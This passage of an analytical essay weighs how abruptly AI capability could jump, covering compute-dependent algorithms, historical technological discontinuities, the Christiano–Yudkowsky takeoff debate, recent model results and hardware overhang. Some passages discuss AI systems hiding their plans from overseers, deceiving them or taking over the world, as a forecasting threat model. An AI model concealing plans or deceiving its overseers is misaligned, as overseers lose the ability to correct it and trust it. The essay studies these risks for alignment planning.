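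The size of the effect at other scales is unsettled. Forethought cites another study that estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) suggests that extra experts sometimes mainly shift the scaling line without making it steeper. But if the gain does grow with compute, scale-independent ideas account for an even smaller share of past progress than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

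FLOP counts also overstate the efficiency of this design, because the machines must still store and update the weights of experts that are not used for a given word. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes how training at the Allen Institute for AI slowed down as the team added experts, although the useful calculation per word hardly changed. The team redesigned much of its training software to reduce the problem, and then trained configurations with up to 1.2 trillion weights on as many as 512 chips. A developer therefore needs memory, fast connections between chips and skilled engineers to achieve the efficiency implied by the FLOP counts.

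Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers should depend on scale, because a model that never succeeds gives the training nothing to reward. If a model tries each problem 64 times and succeeds on 5% of attempts, it will produce about three good solutions per problem to learn from, but if it succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, it will almost always produce none. This kind of training would probably have achieved little on a model as weak as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it in 2019.

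Forethought also reports that small models trained this way level off at much lower ability than large ones. But nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning training changes with scale. Measuring this would be difficult because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages that also affect the result, and because its main value may be helping models with unfamiliar problems, for which there is no agreed test.

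Some methods become less useful as compute grows. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but helped less as compute increased, until not filtering at all worked best. If that result holds widely, some data improvements that worked well for small models will help frontier models less.

### Slower ideas or larger pools

Forethought draws two opposing inferences from this. The more obvious is that progress in ideas would slow if compute were fixed. If past software gains depended on ever-larger training runs, the historical rate overstates what researchers, human or AI, could achieve with a constant supply of chips. This weakens premise 5, the claim that automated research would speed up ideas much more than hardware. It also means that a cap on the size of training runs would hold back algorithms as well as hardware.

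The other inference is that the past may be a poor guide. Forethought describes pools of ideas, each of which becomes available when compute reaches a certain level. Researchers have had years to explore the pools available to small models, but those that become available at 10^32 FLOP are unknown and could be much richer. An automated research effort that began at that scale might find many improvements that would not work with today's compute, even if compute then stopped growing.

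Larger runs would also make good ideas easier to notice. At small scale, even a careful researcher can easily mistake a slight advantage for the effect of better tuning. If nobody had invented the transformer until now, even a clumsy version would beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold, which would be hard to miss. A method that would give a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if someone first found it years later on much bigger machines. This makes it more plausible that an idea can deliver a large gain at once (premise 2).

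Experiments support the case for slower progress, though they involve small models and depend heavily on one historical transition. The case for richer pools of ideas rests mostly on analogy, such as Forethought's observation that organising 10,000 people well brings greater gains than organising ten. Both could be true, since progress might slow whenever compute stops growing but still be fast if compute stops growing at a very high level.

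A company with a fixed stock of chips can still enlarge its largest training run for a while. If that run uses a tenth of the company's yearly compute, the company could make it up to ten times larger by giving up everything else. Under the cube-root rule used earlier, a tenfold larger run would roughly double the advantage of a scale-dependent method. But the company would have to take those chips away from the experiments its human or automated researchers use to look for the next idea.

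## How large and how common abrupt jumps are

According to premise 2, an idea can deliver a large gain at once. A method discovered late, on much bigger machines, might make compute a hundred times as productive. But in a field where effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, a hundredfold gain equals less than two years of ordinary progress. Whether that is large depends on how much time there would otherwise have been to solve alignment.

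### Measuring a jump in years

A jump is a rise in capability, over a short time, that would have taken much longer at the previous rate. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have brought the same improvement. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses this measure. AI Impacts is a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level ability at most kinds of mental work. For a gain in effective compute, the size is

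years = ln(gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better software makes it three times as productive each year, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A method with a tenfold gain then equals about 0.9 years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from much smaller experiments and first put the transformer's 2017 advantage over the LSTM at 91-fold, which equals about 1.8 years of progress. Their revised figure of 77-fold equals about 1.7 years.

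The same gain equals fewer months of ordinary progress when that progress is faster. If effective compute grew 50-fold a year, the tenfold gain would equal seven months of progress and the 91-fold gain 14 months. The discovery would still be as dangerous, because faster ordinary progress shortens the alignment window in the same proportion. With the thousandfold gap between visible and dangerous systems assumed earlier, a tenfold gain removes a third of the window and a 91-fold gain about two-thirds, whatever the yearly growth rate.

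The formula assumes that the whole gain from a new method arrives at once, which rarely happens. In 2021 Christiano said that the transformer isn't very visible on a graph of translation quality over time. Its first versions competed with older systems that engineers had spent years refining, and much of its advantage appeared later, as training runs grew.

The size of a jump also depends on what people measure. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, according to AI Impacts (2015), but they were not clearly an improvement in cost. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

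The size of a jump in AI also depends on the unit used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, more than twice that of Opus 4.5. That step added more hours than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was only a little more than one doubling. Researchers usually count doublings because the historical record then forms a fairly straight line, but nobody has shown that doublings of task length are the natural unit of ability.

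### What the laboratory sees and what the public sees

Some jumps are abrupt even for the people who build the system. They train a model with a new method and find it far ahead of anything they had a few weeks before, so they have no intermediate versions to study. Other jumps look abrupt only to the public. A company may improve a system for a year before announcing it, and outsiders then see a finished product with no visible predecessor. In a live exchange in September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether OpenAI's programming assistant Codex was such a case. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, but he was comparing it with assistants already on the market rather than with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI.

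A jump that looks abrupt only to the public is less serious for alignment, because the developer had intermediate versions and could have tested them for dangerous behaviour. Outside researchers and governments lose that time for testing unless the developer gives them access before release.

Benchmarks can also make a moderate improvement in skill look like an abrupt jump. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the task on 11% of attempts, while one that succeeds 95% of the time completes it on 60%. Such a jump can still have sudden economic effects, because buyers may care only about completed tasks.

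### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts studied how often technologies jump by examining 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each new record, they extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years ahead of it the record was. They called a jump large if the record was more than 100 years ahead of the trend, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible reading of the earlier trend.

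AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* describes ten events that met both conditions.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 100 | Start of a rapid series of pyramids |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electric signals replaced ships |
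| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The same, after the first cable failed |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 | Valuable crossing and a new theory of design |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Army wanted range at any cost in accuracy |
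| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | New physical process and huge investment |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing | about 500 | Long range required very high speed |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | New class of material |

Several of these jumps followed smooth progress that the measured trend didn't show. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 30 miles per hour, only about six years before ocean liners averaged that speed, but it couldn't fly 1,600 miles. Aircraft kept getting faster and flying further, and in 1919 one crossed the Atlantic without stopping, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone who had followed the speed and range of aircraft could have expected this, and had 16 years of working aircraft to study. If AI progress includes jumps like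 this one, alignment researchers could still learn a great deal from the earlier systems.

Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for premise 2. They relied on fission, which physicists had only recently discovered, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material to sustain itself. By the time governments realised that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth spending enormous sums on. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

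Some estimates of a jump's size depend heavily on how the earlier trend is extended. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and extending that curve instead reduces the jump to 11 or 13 years.

### From selected cases to a base rate

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large and robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. According to the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a quicker survey of 50 technologies, AI Impacts started with things that somebody suspected of being abrupt, dropped those that looked weak after brief research, and collected data only on the rest.

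In the quicker survey, between 4 and 12 of the 50 technologies (8% to 24%) had probably seen a big jump. If we treat this as the share of ordinary technologies that would pass the AI Impacts screening, and assume that 32% of those would prove large and robust, we get a base rate of roughly 3% to 8% over a technology's recorded history. This estimate is very crude because the two projects used different methods and lists, but it suggests how much selection might inflate the headline figure.

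The jumps were also concentrated in trends that concerned a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 such trends, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. People work hard on main performance, so they have usually made the easy gains already. With only six trends, though, the absence of jumps could be chance. If each trend had a 32% chance of containing a large jump, there would still be about a 10% chance that none of the six did.

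Across all the trends, large and robust jumps accounted for 16% of progress on a logarithmic scale. Christiano has guessed that big jumps account for about 10% of algorithmic progress on problems people care about. Most progress therefore seems to be gradual, but the most important discovery could still be one of the jumps.

Progress often speeds up after a jump. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After 1987 the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. AI Impacts made this observation quickly and recommends checking it. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump would reduce the time available to solve alignment both through the immediate progress and through the faster progress that followed.

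The study included two AI trends, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. The best chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, apart from a point around 2007 that was four or five years ahead of trend. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of trend in image recognition, based on just two years of earlier competition results. But a ten-year threshold is far too high for alignment purposes. At 12-fold growth a year, a ten-year jump would require about a 60-billion-fold gain. A two-year jump would fall well below the study's threshold and might still use up most of the time available to solve alignment.

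### Arguments for a jump near human-level AI

AI might be unlike other technologies. AI Impacts reviewed the main reasons to expect a jump around the development of AGI and found none convincing, but it considers the question open.

One suggestion is that intelligence depends on a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it will get most of the benefit at once. AI Impacts replies that few of the many simple things people have invented caused jumps. It would change its view if someone gave a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and showed that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

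Others point out that software is easy to copy, so there could be millions of copies of the first AGI within days. Copying can amplify a jump in capability, but only if the new software is much better than what it replaces. A new music player can also be copied quickly, but it normally replaces one that is only slightly worse and already widely used. The same would be true of AGI only if slightly weaker AI systems were already in wide use when it arrived.

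A subtler argument for abrupt jumps is that machine abilities are uneven. A self-driving car must be good enough at every part of driving before anyone lets it on the road, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore improve abruptly when such cars arrive. AI Impacts answers that technologies replace each other all the time without large jumps, and that a new technology can usually take over part of a job before it takes over the whole. AI entered programming this way, first completing lines and later doing whole tasks.

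Nearly all these replies assume that jumps are rare in general, so they are weaker if jumps are more common. AI Impacts called the base rate extremely low when it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years of progress. Its fuller study found ten jumps of more than a century, and it concluded that large jumps were more common than it had thought, though still not very common. Its conclusion about AGI needs a similar adjustment.

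### Christiano and Yudkowsky on continuity

Christiano argued for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that for most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to make and nearly as useful, so if many people are trying, someone will build the worse version first. In his view, investment incentives strengthen the argument. If a company can raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over.

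On this view, jumps occur in neglected fields. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the board game Go, at which AI improved very suddenly in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional. Christiano attributed the speed to how little had been invested in Go programs before DeepMind arrived. A large laboratory that takes over a problem from individual programmers can make several years' progress at once, but nobody can do the same in a field that already receives billions of dollars.

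Yudkowsky accepts that progress will always have been continuous in some sense, but denies that this offers much protection. A tiny, smooth change in design can cause an abrupt change in output. The first nuclear reactor had a predecessor that could almost sustain a chain reaction, which was the same pile of uranium and graphite an hour earlier. If each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out, but if it causes 1.001, the reaction grows without limit.

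Yudkowsky also rejects the assumption that similar technologies have similar effects. As Yudkowsky and Christiano record, he asked which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. His main example is human intelligence, which evolved quickly from that of other apes. An AI that can hide only 95% of its plans has reason to behave well, but one that can hide all of them may act on them. Regulation could have a similar effect by keeping moderately capable systems out of the economy until one appears that can ignore the rules. In both cases, ability might rise smoothly while its visible effects appear all at once.

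A smooth loss curve doesn't necessarily make a model's abilities predictable. Researchers can forecast next year's loss quite well by extending the curve, but nobody can tell from it the loss at which a model will be able to break into computer networks or deceive its overseers, which are the abilities that matter to alignment.

Christiano's best reply was that if an AI could improve itself beyond all control in a day, then one that could do it in a month should have existed years earlier and would have transformed the world first. He also complained that Yudkowsky's view ruled out very little in advance. Because it allowed AI to stagnate, leap or improve steadily, he thought it deserved no special credit when a leap occurred. Yudkowsky answered that most of the future is hard to predict, and that Christiano was the one predicting a particular curve of progress.

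Other participants noticed a weakness in the appeal to crowded fields, which is that its predictions depend on where one draws a field's boundary. In 1903 flight as a whole was fairly crowded because it included balloons and airships, but few people were working on aeroplanes. Likewise, AI could be crowded while a small group works almost alone on the method that turns out to matter. Yudkowsky's example was EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari games from perhaps a quarter of the experience that the best version of an earlier DeepMind system needed. Christiano replied that few people had been working on that problem and that earlier years had also brought two- and fourfold gains. But he agreed that his view depends on dangerous AI coming out of the well-funded mainstream.

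That condition looks more likely to hold now than it did in 2021. The leading companies spend billions on training and research, and they quickly test promising methods from elsewhere. Money can't guarantee that nobody has overlooked something important, and Christiano never claimed it could. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, one not preceded by the four-year doubling of world output he expected. The two men therefore disagree more about how much a plan should depend on avoiding a jump than about whether one is possible.

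### Reasoning models and the mathematics olympiad

In early 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google both reached the gold standard. Since Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, the result should double the odds of his view relative to Christiano's, which is a modest shift.

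The result came from reasoning models. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, presents them as part of steady progress, in which AI mastered mathematics tests whose problems would take top human contestants about 0.1, then 1, 10 and finally 100 minutes each. OpenAI's model worked under exam conditions, in two 4.5-hour sessions without internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

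Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes the gold medals to how hard that year's problems happened to be. Both companies' models solved the same five of six problems, which was just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. If one of the five had been slightly harder, the same models would have missed gold and the result would not have caused a sensation.

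Reasoning itself was still a large advance. Epoch AI estimated a roughly tenfold gain, equivalent to 0.9 years of progress at 12-fold growth a year. The idea alone probably contributed less, because the models also used more computing at run time. OpenAI had a prototype before it had a product, so outsiders saw the advance later.

### ARC-AGI-3

Scores rose more sharply in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation paper that introduced the test in March, reports that people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets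 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Nobody can express this jump as a number of years, because there was no earlier progress on the test to compare it with. AI Impacts leaves such cases out of its count because any first step up from zero is infinitely large by this measure. Percentage scores also exaggerate change in the middle of the range, where many problems are similarly difficult and a small improvement can be enough to solve many at once.

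The previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, provides a rough comparison. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. In log-odds, which stretch out the two ends of the scale, scores on the newer test rose about twice as fast per month as scores on the older one. That is very quick, but it could reflect a steep, steady climb through several models. The 30-point difference between two setups for the same model also shows how much a score can depend on the software around the model.

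### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-measured recent candidate for an abrupt jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.7 points a year on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Judging by the published graph, Mythos Preview scored about 161, compared with about 153 for Opus 4.6 two months earlier, a gain of about eight points that would have taken about six months at the previous rate.

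Anthropic also fitted separate trend lines before and after particular models. With the break at Opus 4.6, progress speeds up 4.28-fold, so two months bring as much progress as about 8.6 months did before. With the break one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the speed-up is only 1.86-fold. These estimates are fragile because the new line rests on very few models and release dates depend partly on business decisions. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, much of the apparent acceleration would have vanished.

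Subtracting the two months that passed leaves a jump of four to seven months. At 12-fold growth a year, that equals a two- to fourfold gain in effective compute. A new idea could produce this gain, but so could a training run two to four times larger than usual.

Anthropic says that the advances came from human research, without significant help from AI, but it has kept the details secret. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suspects that larger or better pre-training was responsible and guesses that the run used about 10^27 FLOP. That would be close to the long-run trend for the industry's largest runs, so compute explains the jump only if Anthropic had previously been below that trend. Some evidence suggests that it had. According to leaked information, Mythos was the first of a new, larger class of models. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old capability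 trend, which is consistent with size having made much of the difference.

Later results are also evidence against a lasting acceleration. Before Mythos Preview, time horizons had been doubling roughly every three months. If they had started doubling every month, models would have been completing tasks of more than 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. In November, METR instead reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026).

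If the dangerous level is again a thousand times the visible one, a two- to fourfold gain shortens the alignment window by between a tenth and a fifth. The transformer's estimated advantage would have shortened it by almost two-thirds. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for jumps of a few months, but for much larger jumps it depends on another discovery comparable to the transformer.

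## Hardware overhang and mature hardware

Another discovery comparable to the transformer would abruptly shorten the time available to solve alignment only if the hardware to exploit it already existed, as premise 3 assumes. Researchers call this a hardware overhang, meaning that existing hardware far exceeds what a newly discovered method needs, so developers can immediately scale the method up or run more copies of it.

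The term causes confusion. For *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman asked friends what it meant, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman objects that this isn't a useful idea, because the amount of hardware needed depends on the method, and arbitrarily good methods would need very little.

### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

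*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a popular forecast of a "singularity", or explosive growth in machine intelligence. According to the forecast, chips would keep getting exponentially cheaper, so within several decades more computing power than the human brain has would be inexpensive. Researchers would probably need less than two more decades to write the software, and human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

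It is doubtful that cheap chips alone would lead to working software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg pointed out that hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally dramatic improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected that AI depended on rare insights that have to come one after another. If so, 10,000 researchers working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 working for ten.

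Shulman and Sandberg then asked what would happen once human-level AI existed. Such a system becomes more powerful with more hardware, because its owners can run it faster, enlarge it or run more copies. The speed of the transition therefore depends on how much spare hardware there is when the first system starts working.

If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build the first machine intelligence as soon as the largest computer they can afford is just big enough to run it. That system uses nearly all of the computer, so machine intelligence can at first grow only as fast as new hardware becomes available.

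If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers wait for the missing insights. The finished program then needs only a small part of the hardware they can afford, and they can use the rest to run extra copies or a faster or larger version.

The surplus grows with the length of the wait:

surplus = h^t

Here h is the factor by which computing power per dollar improves each year, and t is the number of years between the hardware becoming good enough and the software arriving. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, the developer can run about 100 copies for the original price of one after a ten-year wait, and about 10,000 after 20 years. Byrnes used a slower rate of 30% a year to explain the falling cost of GPT-2. At that rate, the developer can run about 14 copies after ten years and about 190 after 20.

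People who are optimistic about software should therefore expect human-level AI early, followed by growth at roughly the pace of Moore's law, while pessimists should expect it late, followed by a very sharp rise. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a transition that was late but smooth. He also warned that a late breakthrough would be dangerous because, after years of disappointing results, one last insight could set off an explosion almost at once, when most societies were unprepared. Developers would have little time to make the systems docile, and strong reasons to move first and compromise on safety.

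A late but smooth transition seems more plausible than Sandberg allowed. If the software comes from a long series of partial insights, each one makes AI somewhat more useful and leads developers to use more hardware. They might use up most of the surplus hardware before AI reaches human level. A sharp transition requires AI to remain fairly useless until the last insight. Since 2010, however, AI has become valuable well short of human level, and companies now pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a single training run.

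### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6*, part of Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, explains, Bostrom modelled the growth of AI as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. An overhang lowers recalcitrance because buying computers is easier than having another insight. Bostrom's example is a human-level AI that runs on a personal computer. Its makers could scale it up thousands of times for about a million dollars. If the first system needed a supercomputer, scaling it up would cost far more.

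Bostrom thought a fast or moderately fast transition more likely than a slow one, but he didn't rule out a slow one, because the first human-level AI might come from a huge project that already used very expensive machines, at a time when chips had stopped getting cheaper. He also expected a competitive market to limit the copying of AIs, because owners running more copies would bid up the price of computing until an extra copy cost about as much as it earned.

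Bostrom also worried about a large overhang for reasons other than speed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the reading group, he argued that abundant hardware lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. He also argued that it gives small projects a better chance of succeeding, and he expected those projects to care less about safety.

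### Two meanings of hardware maturity

Writers who call hardware "mature" may mean that there is more cheap hardware than current methods can use well, or that hardware has nearly stopped improving. Either can happen without the other, and they have different consequences.

Plentiful hardware creates an overhang. A typical sign would be that doubling the number of chips barely improves the best AI systems, so developers see little reason to buy more. A new method that could use the existing chips would then take effect very quickly.

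AI companies may still be using every chip they can get when hardware stops improving, so a standstill doesn't necessarily create a surplus. If there is no surplus, a new method brings a single gain, and further progress requires another idea or more chips of the same kind. A standstill would still strengthen premise 1, because ideas would account for more of the remaining progress. Forecasters would also lose the steady improvement of chips as a useful guide. But if the most important ideas save more compute as training runs grow, a standstill would slow progress in ideas too.

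| | Hardware still improving | Hardware hardly improving |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful for current methods | Surplus grows until the missing idea arrives | Surplus remains, and a late idea can still have a sharp effect |
| Scarce for current methods | Progress follows spending and better chips | Progress depends on ideas and on making more of the same chips |

In late 2026, AI hardware is still improving and leading developers want more of it than they have, so it is not mature in either sense. The rule that later breakthroughs are sharper would have an exception if chips stopped improving at about the level that human-level AI needs. In that case, h would be 1 in the formula above, and a longer wait would add nothing to the surplus.

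### How many copies the training machines can run

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. The machines that trained it can therefore run a great many copies as soon as training ends:

copies = training compute ÷ (length of training × compute per second for one copy)

A training run that uses 10^27 FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, requires machines that perform about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. If one copy of the finished model needs 10^15 FLOP per second, the same machines can run about 116,000 copies.

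*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), by devrandom, makes a similar calculation for a real model. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. Each chip can produce about 2,000 word fragments per second from a model of this kind. If each copy of the model needs to produce 40 per second, the cluster can run about 1.2 million copies.

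The size of the model has little effect on the number of copies, because a model with ten times as many weights needs about ten times as much computing both to train and to run. Training on more data increases the number, since it raises only the computing needed for training. Long chains of thought reduce it. If each copy in the first example needed 100 times as much computing to reason through its work, the machines could run only about 1,160 copies.

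This surplus doesn't depend on a new idea, because it comes from the difference between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. The previous model also had this surplus, so it doesn't necessarily make the new model's arrival abrupt. If a million copies of the previous model were also running, researchers have already had a chance to see how large numbers of AI systems behave together.

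LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a different kind of overhang, in which newly discovered algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. If such an algorithm could run the model in the first example with a hundredth of the computing power, the same machines could run about 11.6 million copies.

A method that cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 100 would also let the developer repeat the 100-day run in a single day, or train for 100 days and get a model that would have needed 10^29 FLOP with the old method. With the thousandfold gap assumed earlier, this gain would remove two-thirds of the alignment window.

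Extra copies don't shorten the window in the same way, because each copy is no more capable than before. But they could lower the capability level at which a system becomes dangerous, if a million copies working together could do harm that one could not. Commenters on devrandom's essay disagreed about how much copies add. One pointed out that combining many calls to GPT-4 had brought only small improvements, and expected large groups of AI systems to resemble human organisations, which do more work than one person but aren't much cleverer. Others worried that identical copies would share blind spots. But developers can train one copy on something new and send the updated weights to all the others, which people can't do with what they learn.

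### Chess on old computers

Chess is one of the few fields where an overhang can be measured, because programs from different decades can play the same game and the Elo rating is a standard measure of their strength. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2850. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates how much hardware a more modern program would have needed to do the same.

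The experimenter ran 10,000 matches in which the program Stockfish 8 played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. To imitate slower machines, he limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine, then matched each limit to the processors of a particular year. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level with 68 million instructions per second, slightly less than an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, the 100 MHz 486, which runs at about 70 million. At its largest, the gap between the old and new programs was a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, or slightly more than ten years.

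A year later, the same experimenter repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using measurements of how many positions old processors could examine per second. The date when a home computer could have matched Kasparov moved from 1994 to 1997. Chess programs of the period reached that level on home computers only around 2006, so the gap was still about ten years. The new measurements also show how Stockfish's strength depends on compute.

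| Positions examined per move | Share of full compute | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 1 | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 1/16 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 1/128 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 1/256 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 1/1,024 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1/4,096 | 1903 |

Using 16 times as much compute adds only 97 points at the top of the table, while using four times as much adds more than 500 at the bottom. If AI in general followed this pattern, a large surplus of hardware would make it possible to run many copies of a system but would not make any of them much smarter.

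The experimenter also tested an old program on new hardware. In the first attempt, Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games, which made it impossible to say how much worse it was. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore compares two versions of Stockfish. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, while good home processors became only about eight times faster in the same period. The experimenter attributes 50 to 70 percent of the improvement to better algorithms.

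These results show that a computer can have far more potential than the software of its day can use, but they don't show that such a surplus leads to a jump in capability. Chess programs improved fairly smoothly for decades before Stockfish 8 was released in 2016, and no single insight would have enabled programmers in 1997 to write it.

Researchers in 1997 would also have struggled to develop Stockfish on the machines that could run it. Its programmers test changes by having versions of the program play thousands of fast games against each other, which takes a lot of computing. Hardware that can run a program may be far too slow for discovering it. This weakens the argument for expecting a long wait once hardware is sufficient, because the software may arrive only when researchers have much more computing than the finished program needs. It also suggests that the laboratory that makes such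 a discovery will have computing to spare.

Chess may not be typical of AI. Neural network programs ran less well on old machines. For example, Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000. Some networks wouldn't run on older computers at all because they need too much memory.

### Would weaker systems use up the surplus?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) argues that Bostrom's scenario requires developers to leave useful hardware idle for years, though they have good reasons not to. They would have to develop a promising system on primitive machines, then scale it up enormously just when it needed almost no further work. They would more likely expand the system as soon as it showed promise. By the time it approached human level, it would already be using about as much hardware as they could afford, and a shortage of machines would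 slow their tests.

Grace made a related objection in the reading group. More hardware can partly make up for poor software, so if hardware is cheap, a project should already be using a lot of it before its AI reaches human level. On this view, weaker systems use up the overhang before then.

A possible reply is that the weaker systems lack the insight that makes the hardware useful. Giving them a hundred times as many chips would achieve little, so their owners either don't buy the chips or use them for something else. Once somebody has the insight, the new system can take over all that hardware and is far ahead of its predecessors from the start. For example, as a participant in the reading group suggested, if systems below some level of ability can't learn from text at all, the internet remains unused until a system reaches that level.

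The same participant saw that this reply depends on a jump in the ability to use hardware, when the overhang was supposed to explain why ability would jump. Premise 3 therefore can't support premise 2. An overhang lets developers quickly exploit a discovery that brings a large gain, but it gives no reason to expect such a discovery.

Past insights rarely had their full effect at once. Christiano, quoted by a reader replying to the *Critique*, wrote that important insights have almost always appeared long before anyone needed them, or in a weak form that people then improved over a long period. The transformer fits this description fairly well. Ideas that depend on scale also become easier to notice as computers become more powerful, so researchers are less likely to overlook one for decades while hardware accumulates.

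More chips also help only if a developer can divide the work among them. The *Critique* points out that some algorithms have steps that must run in order, and that finding a parallel version can take a long time. Running separate copies avoids this problem, but making a single copy faster or larger may not.

### Chips that are already in use

Companies now buy AI chips about as fast as manufacturers can deliver them, which seems to leave no room for an overhang. Shulman and Sandberg imagined hardware improving for years while AI researchers had no good use for it. Today AI accounts for much of the demand for hardware, and the chips are in use from the day they arrive.

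But a surplus can exist even when every machine is busy. If a new method does the same work with a hundredth of the computing, a data centre fully occupied by that work has a hundred times the capacity it needs. The owner can also stop less valuable work and switch those machines to the new method. A shortage of hardware for today's methods therefore doesn't mean there would be a shortage for future ones.

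Heavy spending can build up this kind of surplus faster than Moore's law would. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and a method that could have worked on this year's machines is not discovered until three years from now, its discoverers may have 125 times as much compute to use it with. If compute doubled every 18 months instead, they would have only four times as much. But the spending also pays for more researchers and experiments, so a useful method is less likely to remain undiscovered for three years.

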